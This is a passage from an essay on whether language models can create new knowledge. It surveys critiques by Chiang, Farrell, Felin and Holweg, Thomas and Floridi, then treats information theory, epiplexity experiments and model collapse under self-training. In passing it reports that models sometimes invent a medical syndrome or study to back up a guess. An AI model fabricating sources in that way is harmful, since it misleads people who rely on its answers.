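Chiang accepted much of the argument that compression is a route to intelligence, though his comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG seems to reverse it. He agreed that the best way to compress a million sums is to work out and store the rules of arithmetic. He objected that GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had not done so. It nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly, but it was right only about a tenth of the time with five-digit numbers. His comparison was therefore a claim about how far one generation of models had got. It also implied that those models could not produce new results, since a blurry copy contains less than the original.

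Chiang also proposed that a company's willingness to train its next model on text from the last one would be a reason for confidence in that text, though he suspected this would take a major breakthrough. Results since then have been mixed. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the unfiltered output of the one before, unusual things disappear first and eventually the text stops making sense. But DeepSeek trained R1 partly on reasoning that an earlier version of the model had written, keeping only attempts that reached the right answer, and then used R1's output to make smaller models better at mathematics. Unfiltered copying loses detail, whereas checking the answers adds information that the model's output did not contain, namely which attempts were right.

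### Libraries, markets and transmission

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans object to treating a model as a mind. They group it with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which people use to pass on and reorganise what other people know. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers into one number, but nobody thinks the price has a mind. The comparison is not meant to make models seem trivial, since these inventions changed societies enormously without being agents.

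Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, puts a similar view in terms of justification. Hila thinks a model's good record can justify believing its output, but that the model has no reasons of its own because it passes on information that someone else has already justified. On this account, a chatbot is like a railway timetable, which is worth believing although it has no grounds for what it lists.

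Anything that learns gets knowledge from its surroundings, so it is hard to separate language models from people on that basis. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish between systems whose complex behaviour comes from many simple parts, as waves come from water molecules, and "knowledge-in" systems, which extract structure from complex surroundings. Language models belong to the second group, but so do organisms, brains and economies. Krakauer and colleagues instead look for the difference in how much a system can do with a few ideas. The inverse square law, for example, covers gravity, electric charge and sound with one idea, and a physicist who knows it in one field can carry it to the next by analogy. A calculator has many efficient procedures but cannot connect them. They think language models so far have shown the calculator's kind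 of capability, and that the physicist's kind of intelligence is still unproven in them.

Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested the difference between imitation and innovation by asking children, adults and several language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, a teapot with a round base and a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that works. Children usually chose the teapot. The 2023 models did so less often, though the best came fairly close. The test is sensible but small, and passing it would show only that a model can find a new use for a familiar object.

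Another problem with the comparison is that libraries and markets do different things. A library returns the books that people put into it, whereas a market price may be a number that no trader knew before trading began. Even libraries contain results that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found one set of medical papers on what fish oil does to the blood and another, which hardly ever cited the first, on the abnormal blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which the fingers turn white and numb. He combined the two and suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial found that it helped some patients. Every premise was already in print, so a system that "only transmits and reorganises" could still produce new results. The view of Farrell and his colleagues rules them out only if such a system can never combine existing findings as Swanson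 did.

A system that gave an answer nobody had, along with the grounds for it, would count against the view that learned patterns only imitate and recombine. Several of the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 fit that description. One can still say that these theorems followed from what mathematicians had written, but the systems produced proofs that were not in that writing, which no library has done.

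Evans has evidence that fits the social half of the comparison better. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a collection of short essays by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), he reports that scientists who adopt AI tools receive 160 per cent more citations but ask a narrower range of questions, because they move towards established fields with a lot of data. He writes that AI "completes or kills fields much faster than it creates new ones". Scientists choose whether to adopt these tools, so some of the citation gap may reflect differences between adopters and non-adopters. Still, we would expect the narrowing if the tools were good at producing new results within existing concepts but gave little help in starting new fields.

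### What the Wright brothers believed

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make the broadest version of this case in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They regard a language model as a generalised translator, which turns one way of saying something into another way of saying the same thing, and they do not believe it can generate new knowledge except by random fluke. They ask the reader to imagine a model in 1633 trained on everything published by then. Its answers about Galileo would agree with Aristotle and Ptolemy, because most of the texts did, and would probably support astrology too, since the astronomer Tycho Brahe and other learned people had written in favour of it.

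Their main example is flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly. Lord Kelvin, perhaps the most eminent physicist of the day, said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. In 1903, after a machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley failed in public, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. Anyone who fitted their beliefs to this evidence would have bet against the Wright brothers, who flew that December.

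Felin and Holweg think the belief was useful because it changed what the brothers looked at. LeConte had noted the weight of birds, while the Wrights watched how birds hold their wings when they turn. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes and collect their own figures. Felin and Holweg call the gap between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry". They argue that new knowledge depends on such gaps, because without the belief nobody would run the experiments that produce the evidence. In their view, a system that learns by reducing its errors on existing data has no reason to create such a gap.

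The example is stronger than they make it, because LeConte's data was sound. Suppose a bird doubles in every dimension. Its weight goes up eight times but its wing area only four times, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the bird must fly about 1.4 times as fast. The power it needs is proportional to weight times speed, so that goes up about 11 times, but its muscles are only eight times as heavy and supply only about eight times the power. Past some size, then, a bird cannot keep itself in the air. The limit LeConte found is real, but it applies to muscles, and a good enough engine can overcome it. We can learn this from a theory of lift and power, but could not have learned it from a list of birds, however long.

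However, the Wright brothers did not have to rely on belief alone for their theory of flight. George Cayley, an English engineer, had separated the problem of lift from the problem of propulsion about a century earlier, and the Wrights studied his work. In the 2026 essays, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School notes that they built on 30 years of aviation research and failure, and argues that most innovation combines existing pieces. Felipe Csaszar, a strategy researcher at the University of Michigan, adds that people too "learn only from the data of past experiences". Galileo had an advantage over a language model trained on texts available in 1633, because he had seen moons circling Jupiter through a telescope. Part of the difference that Felin and Holweg attribute to reasoning therefore comes from access to instruments.

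Felin replies that "recombination" explains very little. The number of possible combinations is astronomical and most are worthless, so something has to pick out the few worth trying, and he thinks only a theory about what causes what can do that. This is a serious point, but learned patterns can also narrow the choices. The chess master's stored patterns, for example, bring to mind a handful of the dozens of legal moves. Whether a model's preferences are good enough for invention has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence so far is mixed. Lakhani and the computer scientist Jessica Hullman cite the same 2024 study, by Léonard Boussioux and colleagues, on opposite sides. Lakhani stresses that ideas from people working with AI were more valuable than those from a human crowd, while Hullman stresses that ideas from models were less novel.

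Felin and Holweg's claim about frequency is weaker. They write that a model treats as true whatever its training text says most often. The three-sentence model in the Dr. Seuss example works like that, but a large network predicts from its whole context, so it can set out a minority view when the context calls for one. Training on correct answers does not depend on how often the text makes a claim. Felin and Holweg also cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet, as a test of whether a machine can solve problems it has not memorised, and thought AI systems were failing it. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on the harder second version, according to figures from the test's organisers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

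In 2026 Felin repeated that a model "can say nothing useful about the future" except to summarise how people talk about it. Csaszar and two colleagues had meanwhile tested a similar claim, as the University of Michigan reported in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (2026). They asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects then raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. On a scale where 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was unrelated to the outcome, the best model scored 0.74 and the human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45.

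That refutes Felin's sentence as he wrote it, but not a narrower version of it. Backers of the new projects probably wanted much the same things as backers of the old ones, and Felin accepts that prediction works when the future resembles the past. He cites a 2025 study by Maxime Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in start-ups that resembled past successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally become huge successes. Both findings can be true, since a forecaster can rank ordinary projects well and still miss a rare huge success.

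Felin also suggests a way to run the Galileo experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models called Ranke-4B only on text from before fixed dates, such as 1913, so nobody can accuse them of hindsight. He says these models cannot reason about new problems, but he reports no trial in which one attempted to. A failure would not settle much anyway, because these are small models, and a larger one with practice on checked problems might do better. A success would be strong evidence against him. (The AI researcher Tom Zahavy makes a related argument about Einstein.)

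In their introduction to the same special issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the editors draw more cautious conclusions from the lack of causal reasoning. They rank strategic tasks by how much causal reasoning each requires, then separately ask when companies will trust a machine with them. They leave open, as an empirical question, whether AI will improve at strategy by learning to reason about causes or by some other route. Felin and Holweg cannot answer that question from the training objective alone, because it specifies only what engineers reward, and a system may learn other things in order to earn that reward.

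### Who does the criticising?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations that go beyond the evidence and others try to refute them, not by accumulating observations. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) draws on this idea, and on the physicist David Deutsch's additions to it, to argue that present models cannot create explanations.

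Part of the case concerns cause and effect. Suppose a boiler's records show that the needle on the pressure gauge always rises and falls with the pressure. The records fit the theory that the pressure moves the needle and the theory that the needle moves the pressure equally well. Someone could find out which is right by pushing the needle by hand, but not by collecting more records of this kind. Thomas concludes that learning from observation alone cannot, in general, show what would happen if someone intervened. The mathematics is standard, but it is hard to apply to text because people write about their interventions as well as their observations, and a model can learn from a report that somebody pushed the needle. The argument does limit new results that depend on an experiment nobody has done, but it doesn't limit results in mathematics, where the evidence is a proof.

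Thomas also argues from the design of the network. Once the network's structure, vocabulary and context length are fixed, each setting of its adjustable numbers gives one way of assigning probabilities to the next token, and all the possible settings together make up a fixed family. Training changes which member of the family the model is, but never adds a member. The model's repertoire is fixed, like a pocket calculator's, and Thomas infers that engineers must redesign the model before it can reach ideas outside that repertoire.

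The family is fixed, but it is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and for any one of them a large network has some setting that makes it probable. So for any theory that people could state in a page, including theories nobody has thought of yet, the family already includes a model that would print it. The difficulty is in finding the right setting or the right page, which has little to do with the fixed boundary, and a brain with a limited number of cells has a boundary too.

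People who use chatbots often make a simpler version of Popper's point. The user poses the problem, notices that an answer is wrong and asks again, while the model only supplies guesses for the user to criticise. On this view, any intelligence the conversation shows comes from the user. This describes many conversations accurately, and it can be tested by removing the person and seeing whether the model still produces anything worthwhile.

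DeepSeek did something like this in training R1, when it used a program to do the scoring. People had still chosen the questions and written the program, so some borrowing remained. But Thomas accepts that natural selection creates knowledge without a mind guiding it, and denies only that the knowledge is explanatory. By that standard, trial and reward can create knowledge too. He denies that models can create new explanations, which are close to new concepts, but a new result need not include one.

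There is some evidence that criticism also develops inside models. Evans describes a 2026 study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a model from Alibaba, in which the written reasoning contained arguments between different points of view, although nobody had programmed them in. Harder problems led to more disagreement. But a model that can criticise may not do so when it needs to, as with o3 and the random numbers.

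### Explanations that only look like reasoning

Abduction is proposing a cause to explain a surprising fact. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained is using abduction, but a neighbour may have run a sprinkler. Deduction derives what must follow from premises, and induction infers a rule from repeated cases. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are stochastic at their core and only appear to perform abduction.

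Floridi and colleagues give the example of a riddle in which Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A good model suggests that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then says that slipping seems more likely. They say that the model is reproducing the form of many explanations in its training text, though its answer reads like a detective weighing hypotheses, and that it favours slipping because stories about people slipping on spills are common. They add that where a person would say there is too little to go on, a model tends to guess, and sometimes makes up a medical syndrome or a study to support the guess.

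These are useful warnings about when to trust an explanation. As an account of what models cannot do, the argument has a weakness, because Floridi and colleagues can answer almost any result. If a model beats people at a reasoning task, they can say it may have met many similar examples in training. If it fails on an altered version, they can say the failure shows it never understood the task. If engineers attach another system that checks the answers, that "only proves the point", since the model needed help. Each answer may be right in its own case, but together they leave no performance that could count as reasoning. They could repair this by saying in advance which problems are unlike anything in the training data, and then accepting the outcome.

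The word "stochastic" also adds little to the argument. Floridi and colleagues themselves describe a man, Jones, who tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit whenever it lands heads. His clothes look random to his neighbours but are predictable to anyone who sees the coin. A model that always picks its most probable token uses no randomness when it writes, and nobody would call it a reasoner for that reason alone. So randomness cannot be what stops other models from reasoning.

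They also concede more about what models can produce than their conclusion suggests. They cite a study by Remo Pareschi in which GPT-4 proposed explanations for a crime, and report that investigators found some of them novel and worth exploring, though possibly wrong. They accept that a model's hypothesis might be identical to a person's, and that the difference in process may not matter to the hypothesis's content. They deny that the model can justify the hypothesis. A new result needs justification as well as truth, but the justification doesn't have to come from the same source as the hypothesis.

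For this reason their remark that a language model "proves nothing" goes too far. A text is a proof if each line follows from earlier ones, and a program can check that without knowing who or what wrote it. The remark is much nearer the truth about Bob, since no program can check why he is on the kitchen floor, and somebody will have to ask him.

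## Can computing on existing data produce new information?

A computer-checked proof is trustworthy, but it seems to add nothing new, because the axioms already contained everything that follows from them. Two theorems appear to extend this worry to all computer output. They are the best technical support for Heidi Moore's complaint that AI can only mix information people have already found.

### Two theorems and some coin tosses

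Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice and tells us only the number of heads. Let W, the part of the world we want to know about, be the two results in order. Let X, our data, be the number of heads. W has four equally likely values (HH, HT, TH and TT), so we need two yes-or-no answers, or 2 bits, to identify it. If X is 0 or 2, we know both tosses. If X is 1, which happens half the time, HT and TH are still equally likely and we need 1 more bit. On average, X leaves half a bit of uncertainty about W and removes the other 1.5 bits. This average reduction is the mutual information between W and X, written I(W;X).

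Now let a computer process the note in any way it likes, and call the printout Y. The **data processing inequality** is

I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

and it holds whenever Y depends on W only through X. If the computer prints only whether there were any heads, I(W;Y) is about 0.81 bits. If it copies the note, I(W;Y) is 1.5 bits. No program can do better, because nothing on the note distinguishes HT from TH.

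The note and the printout together contain exactly as much information about W as the note alone, since the computer had nothing else to work from. That total also equals the information in the printout plus whatever the note adds to it, so I(W;X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y). The last term can't be negative, which proves that I(W;Y) can't be larger than I(W;X).

Adding randomness to the computation doesn't produce more information about the tosses. Suppose that whenever the number on the note is 1, the computer tosses its own coin and prints HT or TH accordingly. The printout looks like a full record of both tosses, and its entropy (the average number of bits needed to specify it) rises from 1.5 to 2. But I(W;Y) is still 1.5, because the extra half bit is about the computer's coin. When a language model picks each word at random according to its probabilities, its texts likewise become more varied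 without containing more information about the world.

One argument against machine knowledge considers the state of the world W, a model's training data X and any text Y the model prints. Training and writing are both computations on X, so if nothing else reaches the model, Y can't carry more information about W than X does.

The other theorem is about single objects instead of averages. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. For any function f that a program can compute,

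K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where f(x) is the result of applying f to x, K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a fixed number of bits for joining two programs together. The reason is that a computer can always produce f(x) by first producing x and then running f on it.

For example, let x be a record of 1,000 coin tosses, which almost certainly has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. Let f replace each toss with the number of heads so far. The resulting column of 1,000 numbers takes 10,000 bits to write down at 10 bits each. But a program that keeps a running total might take 200 bits, so the complexity of the column is at most about 1,200 bits. The inequality depends on the length of f's program but not on its running time, so the same limit applies to a calculation that takes a supercomputer a year.

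### Where did AlphaZero's chess come from?

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any person without seeing human games. It started with the rules, played against itself and trained a neural network on the results. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in that network came from.

The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes, and the training program is also short. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of adjustable numbers, but by the second theorem it can be no more complex than the rules, the training program and the random numbers used in the games combined. A computer can produce those random numbers from a short seed. AlphaZero would therefore have learned almost nothing, which Finzi and colleagues regard as clearly wrong.

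Perfect chess play also has very little Kolmogorov complexity, because a program of a few lines could produce it. The program would use minimax, which tries every legal move and every reply to the end of every possible game, then chooses the move with the best guaranteed outcome. But nobody can run it, because there are about 10^120 possible games, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950.

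The first theorem is no more useful here. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, so a reasoner who knows them and has unlimited computing power has no uncertainty about the answer. I(W;Y) is therefore zero whatever AlphaZero does, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. The theorem doesn't limit what a machine can discover about chess, because such discoveries aren't information by its measure. Yet AlphaZero's network clearly contains something, and researchers have even extracted chess concepts from it.

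### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers faced this problem long before chess programs existed. On a standard account, a statement is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities. If a coin is tossed twice, "At least one toss was heads" rules out TT. "The second toss was tails" then rules out HH and TH, which leaves HT. It follows that the first toss was heads, but this conclusion rules out no further possibilities. The same is true of every valid deduction, so on this account a proof never adds information to its premises. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

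*From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post by kothasuhas, gives a modern version using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A very short program could go through every possible string of characters, run Lean on each one and print those that pass. If it ran forever, it would print every theorem that Lean can verify, so by Kolmogorov's measure all of that mathematics contains hardly any information. But with 100 different characters, there are 10^2000 strings of length 1,000 alone, so the program is no practical help to anyone who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true.

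D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, argue that the idea of a conclusion contained in its premises clashes with what we know about computing. For arguments that use words like "every" and "some", no program can always decide whether the conclusion follows. For simpler arguments, built from whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", a program can list every combination of true and false. But 300 statements have 2^300 combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most computer scientists doubt that any method is fast in all cases. (Luciano Floridi is also one of the critics who later argued that language models only appear to reason.)

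Hintikka's own solution was to separate the information a sentence carries on the surface from the information it carries after unlimited analysis. Deduction could then increase the first kind, but his measure covers only a restricted set of deductions. D'Agostino and Floridi look instead at what an inference requires. The inference about the two tosses uses only what the premises provide. Others require a supposition that is not in the premises, which they call virtual information. Suppose the lawn gets wet if it rains, the sprinkler runs if it doesn't rain, and the lawn gets wet if the sprinkler runs. To conclude that the lawn gets wet, someone has to suppose first that it rains and then that it doesn't, and see that the lawn gets wet in both cases.

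D'Agostino and Floridi define a series of logics that allow more and more of this. A computer can handle each one in a reasonable time, but every logic takes longer than the one before. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino, 2013) treats the ideal reasoner, who sees every consequence at once, as a limit that real reasoners approach as their computing power grows. On this view, a deduction can be informative without any new observation. This seems right, and it explains why mathematicians can learn something from a proof of an old conjecture even though they already knew the axioms.

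### Information for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues apply the same idea to data. They argue that both theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They instead limit the computing and look for the shortest two-part description of the data within that limit. One part is a program that captures regularities in the data, and the other is the bits needed to specify whatever the program fails to predict. The length of the program is the data's **epiplexity**, short for "epistemic complexity". The number of leftover bits is its **time-bounded entropy**, which measures how much of the data looks random to an observer with that much computing power.

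For an observer with time to work out the squares, the 1,000 imperfect readings of the falling ball have an epiplexity of about 240 bits, the length of the program that states the law, and a time-bounded entropy of 3,000 bits, which record the errors. A record of coin tosses is nearly all entropy, and a string like 010101… has very little epiplexity or entropy.

For the formal definition, let X be a random variable that stands for the dataset, T a limit on computing time, and 𝒫_T the set of programs that can generate datasets, and calculate the probability of any given one, within that time. Let P* be the program in 𝒫_T that minimises

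|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E is the average over the datasets that might occur. Then the epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, and the time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

The limit T changes what counts as random. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the output has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers with realistic computing power, such output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, here almost a million bits, and hardly any epiplexity. By this measure, a deterministic calculation can therefore output far more information than it was given. The proof assumes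 that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

The increase is small if the calculation is easy to undo. An observer can recover the coin tosses from the running totals just by subtracting each number from the next, so the column of 10,000 bits still adds almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise people who train models on computer-generated data to avoid functions that a short, fast program can reverse.

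But a million bits of apparent randomness are not knowledge, and Finzi and colleagues can prove much less about structure. Under a similar assumption, they show that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. That guarantees only a fixed number of extra bits each time the length doubles, far too few to account for the structure in a network like AlphaZero's. The evidence that computing can create a lot of structure comes from experiments.

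### Three rules for a row of cells

The main experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible combinations of these three values, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues filled 64 cells at random and ran a rule for 1,000 steps to get past the atypical early patterns. They recorded the row, ran the rule for another 48 steps and recorded the new row. They collected many such pairs and trained neural networks of different sizes to predict the second row from the first. They did this for rules 15, 30 and 54, and estimated the two quantities for a test set with 100 million tokens of output.

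Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the estimate relies on the trained networks. Counting the bits needed to store every number in a network would greatly exaggerate how much it has learned, so Finzi and colleagues work out the length of a recipe for rebuilding it. A new "student" network trains on samples from a "teacher", and each training step adds more bits to the recipe the more their predictions of what comes next differ. The total number of bits is the epiplexity estimate.

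| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if either the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is 1, but not both | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Flips if at least one neighbour is 1, otherwise stays the same | Medium | High |

With rule 15, the 48 flips cancel out and the whole pattern moves 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly and had nothing left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, however long they trained. With rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly. This rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, so a network that recognises them can predict part of the outcome without following every step.

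The three rules are equally easy to write down and ran for the same number of steps, but only one produced much that a network could learn. The experiment shows that a calculation can create learnable structure that was not in its random starting row. It also shows that most of the computation can go into shifting or scrambling a pattern, so running a computer for longer does not guarantee learning anything.

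A follow-up experiment makes it harder to say where the structure is. The researchers ran rule 54 for 64 steps and had some networks write out every fourth row while others jumped straight to the last. At small computing budgets, the networks that jumped to the end gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the rule itself, so they didn't need a catalogue of travelling patterns.

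*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated market crises. These simulations can teach a program a lot if it sees only the prices, but their epiplexity can collapse once the program receives the simulator's code. Epiplexity therefore depends on the observer as well as the data, and some of what it measures is a substitute for computing power. In chess that substitute will always be needed, because nobody will ever run minimax on the full game. Openings, tactics and the relative value of pieces are the best that people and machines can have.

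### The murder mystery

A model trained on a program's output may learn to do more than that program does, even though matching the program perfectly gives the best possible score. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that reveals the murderer near the end. A model that can predict the name must have worked it out from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues add that the novelist never had to do this, because a novelist can choose the murderer first and then write a story that fits.

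Arithmetic has a smaller example of the same gap. A writer can produce the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first, so to predict the rest it has to find the factors, which is much harder than multiplying them.

Finzi and colleagues built this gap into artificial data. Their program randomly generates a table of probabilities for each next symbol, like the word table for the Dr. Seuss sentences but with eight symbols. It prints the table with some rows missing, then uses the complete table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict the sequence well, a network has to look up the rows it can see and estimate the missing ones by keeping track of what has followed those symbols so far. The program that generates the sequence doesn't need to estimate any probabilities because it has the whole table.

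The networks first learned to look up the visible rows and later learned to estimate the missing ones. Their predictions eventually matched the best possible using both methods. Their epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when the table was complete or completely hidden, because they needed both methods only when some rows were missing.

A harder version uses rule 30 again, with 32 cells and only four steps, and hides up to five cells of the starting row. If h cells are hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows. The networks still reached the best possible score, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if they were testing every possible row and dropping those the output contradicted.

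These results are good evidence against the claim that a model trained to imitate text can only acquire the abilities that went into writing it, because the networks learned a method of inference that played no part in producing the data. The method was not new to humanity, however, since statisticians have long estimated probabilities by counting. Likewise, the author of a detective novel already knows who committed the murder. This kind of training can also reward a correct answer only if the answer appears in the text. A detective novel eventually names the murderer, so the model's prediction can be checked, but a file on an unsolved murder does not name one. A model might apply what it learned from novels to that file, but predicting the file's text would not show whether its answer was right.

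### Is more structure better?

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether the structure is true, new or useful. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. In one of their tests, they trained some networks on millions of online chess games with the moves first, and others with the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first networks were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

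The measurements are also rough. The simpler of the two estimates compares the network's error on each piece of data when it first saw that data with the error the finished network would make, then adds up the differences. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous, and it is usually several times larger than the student-teacher estimate. Both depend on how well the researchers chose the networks' size and settings. The two estimates mostly rank datasets in the same order, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the totals.

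In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) test the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks, which they call "largely untested". They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity did better on seven standard tests, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in twenty.

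Su and colleagues then used estimated gains in epiplexity to decide which kinds of text a model should see more of during training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tests rose from 42.2 to 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for the best earlier method. This is weak support for the idea, and two of the researchers also worked on the original paper.

Another objection is that the new information comes from the choice of calculation. The blogger lydianottingham raised it against earlier work, which had pointed out that encrypted text carries the same information as the original but is less useful to anyone with limited computing power. Brute force can recover the original by trying every key, but nearly all the keys produce gibberish, and picking out the right one requires knowing what the language looks like.

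This is a fair warning, but it applies less to AlphaZero. The Kolmogorov inequality already includes a term for the calculation, K(f), and for AlphaZero that term is small. The inequality leaves out the work of finding a good f. People spent decades learning how to write programs that play games, and AlphaZero's short training program contains some of what they learned.

### What computing cannot supply

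A fixed set of data can hold information that nobody has extracted yet, but the amount is limited. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) illustrate both points with a search problem in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. One of 1,024 drawers contains a key, and the contents of all the drawers together determine its location, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has opened no drawers has 0 bits. Opening half of them gives 5.5 bits on average, and opening the rest brings the total to 10, the maximum. Zenil and colleagues use the example to distinguish two ways a learner can learn more, by computing further on the evidence it has or by getting new evidence.

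Many facts in physics can be learned only from new evidence. An astronomer with perfect records of every planet's orbit can calculate the product of the Sun's mass and the gravitational constant, but neither number by itself. If everything in the solar system had twice the mass and the gravitational constant were half as large, the orbits would be the same. No analysis of the orbits can distinguish these cases, just as no analysis of the note can distinguish HT from TH. Separating the two numbers took experiments on Earth, most famously Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurement of the pull between lead balls.

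A discovery often requires learning from both existing and new data. Don Swanson suggested fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome using papers already in print, but only a trial could show that it helped patients.

The ceiling also applies when a model trains on its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the data processing inequality to this case in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. If a model generates its own training data in each round, then updates itself, and receives no other information about the skill it should acquire, its information about that skill cannot increase, even if the process uses random numbers.

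Wang and colleagues also tested a system in which one model writes mathematical questions and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct, and both models train on the results. They ran it for 15 rounds, starting from a small Alibaba model. Accuracy on separate problems rose until round 4, levelled off, and began to fall at round 9. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits how much information a model has, not how well it uses that information. The early rounds probably helped the model use what it had already learned from its original training text.

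After each round, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then checked whether the next round's material was hard for it to predict. By round 3 it no longer was, which suggested that the process would soon stop producing anything new.

Other studies have found similar declines. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a pair of models that set and solved problems about short computer programs. Over many rounds, the solver got worse and the problems narrowed to a few repeated types. In an experiment from *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026), a model learned to judge conversations by criteria it had to infer. Its judgements got worse even though the conversations stayed the same.

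Random sampling alone can make models' answers less diverse. Suppose a model outputs "heads" half the time, and its successor copies the proportions in a sample of ten of its answers. If the sample happens to contain six heads, the successor outputs "heads" 60 per cent of the time, and the next model copies a sample of the successor's answers in turn. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two answers differ, and show that with samples of size N this chance falls by an average of 1/N of its value each generation. Here it starts at 0.5 and averages about 0.003 after 50 generations. By then nearly every such line of models outputs only "heads" or only "tails", which reveals nothing about the coin.

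Outside data can prevent this, even if it is a small share of the total. In a simplified calculation that ignores sampling error, Zenil and colleagues mix some real data into each generation. If the real share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the model's original error eventually disappears, even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, it shrinks too fast, and half of the original error never goes away.

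The outside signal can also be a rule or a test, such as a proof checker. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules of chess determined who won, and its network could not change those rules.

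## How models produce sequences and images they never saw

AlphaZero could play games nobody had played because it had the rules of chess. A model that learns from text or pictures has only examples, yet most of what it produces is not among them. The three-sentence model from Dr. Seuss shows how this can happen. It chooses each word using only the word before it, so it treats the "I" in "Sam I am" the same as the "I" in "I do not like green eggs and ham". Because it ignores the earlier words, it can start in one sentence and finish in the other, producing a new one. Some of the novelty in the output of much larger models of text and images also comes from limits on what they take into account.

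### Many routes from few steps

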